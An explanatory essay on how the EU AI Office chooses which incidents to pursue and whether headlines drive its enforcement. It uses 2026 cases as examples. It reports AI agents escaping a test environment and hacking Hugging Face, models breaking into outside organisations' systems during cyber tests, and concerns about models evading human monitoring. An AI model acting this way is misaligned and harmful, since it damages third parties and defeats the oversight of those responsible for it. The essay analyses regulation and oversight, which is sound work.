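# How AI regulators should choose which incidents to pursue, and the risk of enforcement driven by headlines

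## What an AI regulator has to choose between, and with what means

An AI regulator is a public body that checks whether companies obey AI laws and can act against those that don't. It usually hears of more incidents, complaints and suspected breaches than its staff can look into, so it has to choose which to pursue. Lawyers call its freedom to choose enforcement discretion, and courts have set limits on it.

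The main current example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Their providers are the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to investigate these companies, order changes and fine them. By early December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over tests in which their models had hacked other organisations. Formal proceedings open a case that can end in a fine or an order.

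Suppose that the office has one investigation team free and four files to give it. In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools) got out of a test and broke into another company's servers. In another, a chatbot encouraged several users to harm themselves. A third provider has never published the summary of its training data that the Act requires, and nobody has visibly suffered for it. The last file contains no incident at all, just a very capable model and a safety report that looks thin. The break-in has been on front pages for a fortnight. The team can do one of these properly, and it may be busy for a long time: when the Commission began to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, none of the early proceedings led to a fine within the first year, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually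 Have?*

The break-in involves both cyber offence and loss of control. Cyber offence is the use of a model to attack computer systems, whether a person directs the attack or the model acts on its own. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Commission counts both as systemic risks, which it describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Its list, as reported by Help Net Security in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), also includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, without ranking the risks.

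People who follow the office already disagree about where the team should focus. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, said the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She thought cyber risk could be a place to start. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, urged the Commission not to put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, and not to be driven by headlines. Headline-driven enforcement here means choosing cases by how much publicity an incident receives rather than by how much harm action would prevent.

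### How cases arrive

Much of what the AI Office learns about an incident will come from the company whose model was involved. Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is, roughly, one that has already caused harm. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists the kinds: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

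"Without undue delay" leaves a lot of room. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply, narrows it. In the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories promise a first report within a fixed number of days of learning that their model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
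- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties

A reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough for the deadline to start running. The deadlines probably depend on how fast a harm can spread and how much an early warning helps, though the Code gives no reason for their order. They are unlikely to rank incidents by severity, since that would put a hacked server above a death.

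The Code does not list loss of control as a separate kind of incident. A model that copies its own weights outside the company counts as a cybersecurity breach, but one that escapes its test environment and is noticed before it does any damage is a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses, which it treats as supporting data for a company to attach to its report on an incident that did cause harm. So a regulator that relies on incident reports will learn of loss of control mostly after it has hurt someone.

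The first report covers dates, victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response so far. The root-cause analysis, which an investigator would most want, can come later. It has to describe the inputs, the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed. Companies update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file the final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. A regulator that picks its case in the first fortnight, while the press is still writing about it, may well do so without that analysis. The Code's signatories agree that filing a report is no admission of wrongdoing, which presumably makes them readier to file.

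These deadlines bind only companies that have signed the Code. Soares reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, so Meta has to meet only the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". Companies can also contact the Commission informally. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their 2026 incidents before the public heard of them, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

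A second source is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Panel can, by simple majority, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert opens the way to the office's formal powers and needs no prior incident, so it is one of the few ways to give the office an authoritative warning about a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. With the backing of a third of its members, the Panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse. The Panel has informal influence too. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico) reports that the office's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI followed the experts'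 advice.

A company that builds its product on someone else's model can also complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. But the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a reasoned complaint under the company's own name. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Commission keeps the file, including the complainant's name, for ten years after closing it, and the provider can read it when defending itself. A small firm that depends on that provider for its model will hesitate to complain.

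Members of the public have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. It only takes complaints about AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the AI Office alone supervises, and it excludes Articles 53 to 55. Someone who believes that a provider hid a serious incident or skipped its safety tests therefore has no complaint form to use unless they run a business built on the model. People with a professional connection to a provider, however, can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, as Help Net Security described in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

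National authorities, which supervise most other AI systems, also pass concerns to the AI Office. The press has no formal channel, but signatories of the Code promise to check media reports, police reports, social media and incident databases for signs that their models have caused harm, so a newspaper story can reach the Office a week later as an official incident report.

Each channel suits some kinds of problem better than others. Companies have a deadline for reporting harm that they can see and trace to their model. Harm that is spread thinly over many users, and whose cause is hard to prove, has to reach the regulator through individuals, who may not have standing to complain about the model.

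### What the AI Office can do with a case

The AI Office's mildest option is to talk to companies, which it can do informally at any time. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before each of its formal steps.

The next tool is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. *Article 91*, as the European Commission publishes it, allows the Commission to demand the documentation that a provider must already keep and anything else necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. It does not mean the Commission has found a breach. Sending requests takes little staff time compared with reading the answers. In August 2026 the office sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory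 Powers*.

The AI Office can also test the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows this when the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code, and it can hire independent experts to do the work, which matters because it has few evaluators of its own.

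After that the Commission can request measures. Under *Article 93*, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover duties such as documentation, copyright and the training-data summary. That provision omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation under Article 92 that has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It could also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55. But on the plain wording, the moderate remedy of requesting measures requires a full model evaluation first in a cyber or loss-of-control case, and not in a case about a missing training-data summary. The summary case is therefore probably the quickest of the four to finish.

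A provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can shorten the process by making them binding and closing the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle cases in the same way without a finding that they broke the rules.

The last step is a fine, which for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would come to more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Article 101 of the Act sets the same ceiling for a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model, as Mondaq reports. Christoph's figure of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures is wrong. The 7% figure in some press reports comes from a different part of the Act, on banned uses of AI. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net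 Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance may do more harm to the company than a fine.

The office's powers over AI systems go further in some ways than its powers over models. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 made it the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises these systems. Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power over models.

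### How many people there are to do it

A Commission official gave Soares the fullest count of the AI Office's staff at the end of July 2026, with 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other figures include 36, from Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37, from tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament before August that the safety unit had over 40.

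These look like counts of the same unit at different times. tportal identifies it as A3, the one of the six units that oversees the most advanced models, and Stan calls it the evaluation unit. People join and leave, and nobody has explained the differences, so "just under 40" is about as precise as the count can sensibly be. Touzet's estimate that "only about 35 people work on enforcement" is harder to place, because it would fit either the safety team or the compliance team, which together have 72 people.

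The Commission has separately proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, which would bring it to 183. AP, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), wrote as if the office were already adding these people. In Soares's more specific account, the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so it is safer to leave them out of any estimate of what the office could do in 2026.

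Not all 72 staff investigate. PPC Land found that the privacy statement for downstream complaints makes units A.2 and A.3 responsible for the complainants' data, so A.3, the safety unit, seems to be involved in the complaints too. Staff also have to read the answers to information requests, hold the dialogues and supervise the AI systems they took on under the July amendments. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, and it struggles to match what AI companies pay.

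In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. A report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. The workload could outgrow either staffing level. The chairs wrote their chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. The Act, however, presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

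For comparison, they pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has no regulation to enforce. It approached candidates directly, paid well above normal government rates, hired quickly, and recruited technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act is another useful comparison. Christoph notes that it had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases, but its early cases still took more than a year to reach a fine.

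### Whether the law lets a regulator say no

With this many staff, the AI Office will not pursue most suspected violations. American and European courts broadly agree that a regulator may make that choice, but they differ on how much it has to explain.

The leading American case is Heckler v. Chaney (1985). Prisoners on death row asked the US Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency has to weigh whether a breach has occurred, whether its resources are better spent elsewhere, whether it is likely to win and whether the case fits its wider policies. The Court thought judges were badly placed to redo that weighing. The presumption does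 not hold where Congress has written guidelines for the agency to follow. The Court left open whether it would hold if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

EU law gives complainants more protection. Automec, an Italian car dealer, complained to the Commission that BMW had broken competition law by refusing to keep supplying it. The Commission declined to pursue the complaint because the Italian courts were already dealing with the dispute and could apply the same rules. In Automec II (1992), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld that decision. The court held that the Commission may set priorities and reject a complaint that lacks sufficient "Community interest". To judge this, the Commission should weigh how serious the alleged infringement is for the common market, how likely it is to be able to prove the infringement,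 and how much investigation that would take. But it must examine the complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, and a court can review those reasons.

Both of those cases concern a regulator that declines to start. In C-768/21, decided in 2024, the Court of Justice considered whether a regulator that has found a breach can take no further action. An employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and Hesse's data protection authority saw no need for further action, but the customer wanted a fine. The Court held that an authority does not have to use its corrective powers, including fines, where doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the problem and ensure that the law is fully enforced. This may be the case where the company has already ended the breach and made sure it won't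 recur. The authority must still handle each complaint with due diligence.

The AI Act settles less than any of these rulings. It words all its powers with "may": the Commission may request information, the AI Office may evaluate a model, and under *Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) the office "may take the necessary actions" to monitor compliance. Nothing there obliges the office to open a case. The same article gives downstream companies a right to complain. The European Commission promises to examine the information and to tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible or outside its remit, but it does not promise a reasoned decision on the rest. For complaints about AI systems, Article 85 requires only that authorities take them "into account" (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024).

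A rejected complainant would probably cite Automec II and demand reasons. The Commission could reply that complainants in competition cases had procedural rights under a separate regulation, and that the AI Act gives them no clear equivalent. The complainant could also argue that the Commission must rule on the complaint. The Court in Automec II said that the Commission need not rule on an alleged infringement unless the matter lies within its exclusive competence, and Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models. The car dealer in Automec II could take the same competition rules to an Italian judge, but a software company with a grievance about a model has no other authority to go to. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Court's own example of exclusive competence was narrow: the withdrawal of an exemption that the Commission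 itself had granted. But no court has yet ruled on it.

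## What regulators pursued after the AI incidents of 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to AI companies about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had hacked outsiders during tests. Some of what the office did next concerned those hacks and much of it did not, but press reports have often conflated the two.

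### The breaches

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that they acted on their own initiative. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part. METR, a research organisation that investigated independently, counted about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test.

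On 30 July Anthropic said its models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) traces this to Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which mistakenly gave the models a real internet connection when they should have been working in a simulated environment.

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, whereas Anthropic's models met none because somebody had set up the test wrongly. Both cases involve cyber offence, but OpenAI's is the clearer example of loss of control, and an investigator would want to know how well the company's containment works. In Anthropic's case, the more obvious question is how the company checks its contractors.

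On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). By 9 October, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, was citing loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. Punto Informatico reported that the agents had attacked sites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

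### The first requests for information

The Commission said little in public at first. Soares reported on 30 July that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach had been "silence". On 31 July, Commission officials confirmed that the two companies had briefed them privately, and one said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express. It could not yet do so, because its powers did not begin until 2 August.

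The first formal requests followed on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. That date fits with Euractiv's 26 August article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv was already reporting them three days earlier. Mondaq may have taken its date from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published that weekend (the 29th was a Saturday).

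One set of questions, about safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not all of them received it because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The office asked what physical and cybersecurity measures companies use to prevent a person or an AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

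These are general questions about a company's safety practices. The part closest to the July breach is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which Virkkunen mentioned later in remarks to the Scientific Panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) lists it under security. The office could well have asked all of this without the Hugging Face breach, since the Act already requires these providers to assess and reduce such risks. Still, the incidents were clearly on Virkkunen's mind that week. On 25 August she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU regarded loss of control as one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

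The other set of questions, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv. The Commission had picked developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier reported that many others had published only sketchy summaries. Boursorama seems to count "more than thirty" recipients across both sets, so the exact split is uncertain, but most of the companies the office contacted in August were probably asked about copyright or training data.

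The office's letters bear on the charge that headlines drive enforcement, because nobody had been hacked over a missing training-data summary and newspapers had no single event to cover. The office started with a duty, checked who had failed to meet it or had ignored an informal approach, and wrote to them. This is close to planned supervision, in which a regulator chooses firms and problems in advance and checks them whether or not an incident has occurred.

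None of the recipients faced an immediate penalty. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine for not responding.

On 1 September, Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, confirmed the requests and their two subjects but would not list the recipients. Asked about the hacks, he said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and took the matter very seriously, according to Boursorama.

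### The questions about the incidents themselves

The office took much longer to ask formally about the breaches. According to the European Commission's page on the Scientific Panel, the Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what new models do.

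In an interview published the same day, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests and said that several Chinese firms had received binding requests too, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She also said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, and that biological weapons and terrorism could be graver dangers later. Together with her August remark about loss of control, this was the closest she came in these months to publicly ranking the risks, though the office has no obligation to choose its cases based on what she said in an interview.

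The reports from the following week are harder to sort out. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin relayed the story but warned that her outlet had not independently verified it. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in a speech in Dublin that day were security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, the same subjects as in the August letters. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that the Commission had approached both companies in October, specifically about the breaches.

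Virkkunen herself gave a later date, telling four journalists in Lisbon that the office had sent "specific questions" about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, 6 November. ECO published her account on 9 November. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, which would fit one in August and one in November. The simplest explanation is that some of the October stories described the August letters, whose recipients Virkkunen had only just named. The office may also have sent an extra round of informal questions in October. Her date is the best available for a formal request about the incidents, because she gave it on the record.

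She said she was asking again because the office still lacked an overall picture, even though the companies had reported incidents to it, as they must. She added that other companies had also had incidents, that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The last point seems slightly at odds with the officials' statement in July that both companies had briefed them before publication. The two accounts could both be true if the companies warned the Commission about the well-known breaches and it learned of smaller ones from the press.

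In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Scientific Panel had discussed that subject a month earlier, which may well have shaped the questions. Punto Informatico reported that the requests followed the experts' advice, but if it meant the advice given on 9 October, this can't be true of the August letters.

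Outside groups wanted the office to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with every available step, from evaluations of models to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. Written questions do not depend on a foreign government's permission in the same way, which may be one reason the office has relied on them.

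### What the Commission has confirmed

OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission by early December, on 24 November according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open as early as that month, though the decision might slip to January. Its sources said the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether the Act covers such a failure is disputed.

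Bloomberg's sources for this asked not to be named because the information was confidential. The Commission itself said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, without confirming or denying a plan to open proceedings.

The Commission has said publicly that it sent general requests in August, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in November, and received answers. It has not said that either company broke the law, and it has not announced formal proceedings. Several outlets, including Punto Informatico and Constantin's, were already writing in October that the Commission was "investigating" the two firms. That is fair in everyday language, although a request for information is legally only a preliminary step.

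Bloomberg's report is still worth taking seriously because the Commission has acted in the order it said it would. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow. But it would be a mistake to treat the proceedings as a decision already taken, or as evidence that the AI Office has found a breach.

### Grok, the FTC and the Australian inquiry

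Earlier, in January 2026, the Commission had opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. The case concerns Grok, the AI tool built into X, Help Net Security reports. The images had begun to spread widely around the turn of the year, so the Commission opened its investigation within weeks of the public outcry. For the agent breaches, it was still assessing written answers more than four months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

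Three things may explain the difference. The Commission had already enforced the Digital Services Act for years, but its powers over AI models did not yet exist when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Evidence was also easier to get in the X case because anyone could see the images, whereas the records of what an agent did inside a test belong to the company that ran it. Finally, the images had identifiable victims, some of whom could complain for themselves.

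An August article in Help Net Security gave no outcome for the Grok case. By then the EU had amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. A regulator that meets the same conduct after that date will be able to apply the ban directly instead of arguing from a platform's general duties.

In the United States, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. If so, the breach can't have prompted the inquiry, although it may have changed what the agency asks. Virkkunen told the journalists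 in Lisbon that several American states are investigating too.

Australia has a parliamentary inquiry into the breach of a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a largely second-hand account, lists access to the portal among incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A parliamentary committee can call witnesses and recommend new laws, but it does not decide whether a company has broken existing laws and cannot fine it. The inquiry is therefore better evidence of political attention than of how a regulator would use its investigators.

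### How far publicity explains the choices

The table compares the cases, with time measured from the first public disclosure of each incident. For the agent breaches, it lists the general letters from August separately from the questions about the incidents themselves.

| Trigger | Harm alleged | Tool used | Time from publicity to first formal step | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Intrusion into another company's systems | Requests for information under the AI Act | 39 days to general questions, about 16 weeks to questions on the incident | Commission assessing replies; unnamed sources expect formal proceedings in December or January |
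| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Intrusion into outside systems | Requests for information under the AI Act | 25 days to general questions, about 14 weeks to questions on the incidents | Same as for OpenAI |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems | Intrusion into outside systems | No request about the incident that the Commission has announced | Not applicable | None announced |
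| Missing training-data summaries and unanswered copyright questions | Rights holders cannot tell whether developers used their work | Requests for information under the AI Act | No single incident; 22 days after the powers began | No finding announced |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Abuse of the people depicted, possibly including children | Formal investigation under the Digital Services Act | A few weeks | Investigation opened; new ban in the AI Act |
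| Safety concerns about AI laboratories | Not set out in public | FTC inquiry | Reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach | Inquiry confirmed on 30 September |
| Breach of a Medicare portal | Unauthorised access to a public health service | Parliamentary inquiry in Australia | Unclear | Cannot itself lead to a fine |

Google is the most useful comparison because its model, like Anthropic's, got into three outside organisations during a cybersecurity test. When Virkkunen described the November questions, she said that other companies had had incidents but named only OpenAI and Anthropic. An office that followed headlines would do the same, because the two July disclosures were the first of their kind and made news around the world.

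An office that chose cases by severity might have done the same, since hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's containment had failed. Timing could also explain it, because Google's disclosure came seven weeks after Anthropic's and the office may not have reached it yet. Or the office may have questioned Google without announcing it. The most publicised incidents of 2026 were also among the earliest and most serious, so a comparison of three companies can't show whether publicity, timing or severity explains the office's choices.

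The Commission knew about the main breaches before the public did, but it did not formally ask about them until November, well after the first wave of coverage, although new disclosures had kept the subject in the news. This delay is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that regulators open cases because of front-page stories. Publicity seems to have had a less direct effect. Press reports alerted the Commission to incidents it had not known about, which showed that the companies' own reports were incomplete. Asking for a full count was a sensible response, wherever the first tip came from.

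It is harder to tell whether the Commission would have prepared formal proceedings without the publicity. The office was able to send dozens of requests for information in August, but it can open few formal cases. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the first two formal cases under these powers will both concern incidents that were already famous, and neither will involve a company that failed to publish a training-data summary. That would be a better reason to worry about the influence of headlines than anything the office did in August.

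It would still be weak evidence, because the Commission did not publish the list of companies it wrote to in August. What people know about its choices comes mostly from interviews and leaks, and journalists ask about the incidents their readers have heard of. Any list of cases drawn from news reports will therefore lean towards newsworthy incidents, even if the regulator picked its cases at random. The table above would look the same if the office were quietly questioning a company about a chatbot that had harmed vulnerable users, or had looked into a whistleblower's tip and dropped it.

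A fair test would need the incidents that the office decided not to pursue, which are also missing. Suppose that it received 40 serious incident reports in its first four months and followed up six, five of which had been in the newspapers. That would suggest that headlines influenced its choices if only ten of the 40 had received any coverage, but it would be unremarkable if 35 had. The Commission has the companies' incident reports, so it could publish such figures by type of harm without naming anyone.

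## The case for putting cyber offence and loss of control first

Some people would have put OpenAI and Anthropic first with or without the publicity. In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's powers began, a group of researchers and campaigners sent an open letter to Virkkunen and to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The signatories included several members of the European Parliament, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI. According to CERNAI, a University of Pavia centre whose director also signed, the letter calls on the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. Soares reports that the signatories wanted the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve" and thought the rules would be credible only if it was willing to impose penalties.

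The letter calls for vigorous enforcement, but it doesn't put hacking ahead of other systemic risks such as biological weapons. The idea of starting with cyber comes from Touzet, whose organisation, SaferAI, was one of those behind the letter. She told Soares that the office should concentrate on a few leading providers because it has so few enforcement staff. She also wanted it to move early because she expected its first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

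Virkkunen came close to the same ranking in her remarks on loss of control in August and on cybersecurity in October. On 24 August she also said hostile actors were ready to exploit AI (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*).

Supporters tend to make parts of the argument separately. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. The possible harm is very large, and some of it may be permanent.
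2. Few companies can cause it, so a small team can cover them all.
3. Courts and victims can't put it right afterwards.
4. No other authority has both access to the models and the legal power to make providers change them.
5. Capability is rising quickly, so a regulator that waits for the harm will act too late.

Cyber offence and loss of control don't fit all five steps equally well.

### How large the harm could be, and whether anyone could undo it

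Virkkunen said in August that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security. The Irish Times (2026) quoted a much stronger warning that, for someone young and healthy, an AI catastrophe "just might be your highest mortality risk" over the next few years. That is a prediction, and nobody has measured the risk. On cyber offence, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned more specifically that attackers could soon turn advanced AI against critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies.

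The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group have recommended letting lower-risk uses of AI move faster but strengthening testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They did so in a joint statement from 16 November, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They also wanted the EU to enforce the whole AI Act and its other relevant laws, so their statement supports taking extra care over irreversible harm more than it supports putting cyber offence and loss of control first.

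Irreversibility is a stronger reason to prioritise loss of control than to prioritise most hacking. If a model copied itself to computers that its developer couldn't find, no court order to the developer would bring it back. A company whose servers a model has broken into can usually restore its data, fix the weakness and sue. Hugging Face knows who ran the agents that attacked it, and OpenAI has the money to pay damages. Some cyber harm is permanent, such as the publication of stolen medical records, and an attack on a power grid could cost more than any company could pay. But courts can repair the damage from most of the incidents so far.

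Victims are in a weaker position with the regulator than in court, because the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties. Supporters can fairly say that if the office doesn't examine a company's safety tests on its own initiative, the people those tests protect have no easy way to make it do so.

### A small team and a few companies

Virkkunen said that the office sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. (This suggests that the "more than 30" companies in earlier reports covered both sets.) The AI safety team has 38 people, or nearly four for each of the ten companies. That isn't many, since some of them have other work, but it is enough to know each company well. If the same people had to cover every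 provider of a general-purpose model, they could do little more than read documents.

Matthieu Delescluse, who heads the unit, said early in 2026 that it was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models, tportal reports. By March, the Commission had also hired METR and other specialists to help it spot signs that models were evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times.

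Supporters can also point to competition between the companies. Virkkunen told reporters it had become so fierce that companies might release products without enough testing. A company that slows down to test more carefully may lose customers to the others, so a regulator that presses all ten at once can get them to do more testing than any of them would readily do alone.

But the number of companies may not stay at ten. In its Action Plan, the Commission says that a small number of models now have the most advanced capabilities, but that open models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. It expects criminals to gain access to those capabilities over time. A safeguard at OpenAI or Google does not restrict an open model with similar capabilities a year later, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

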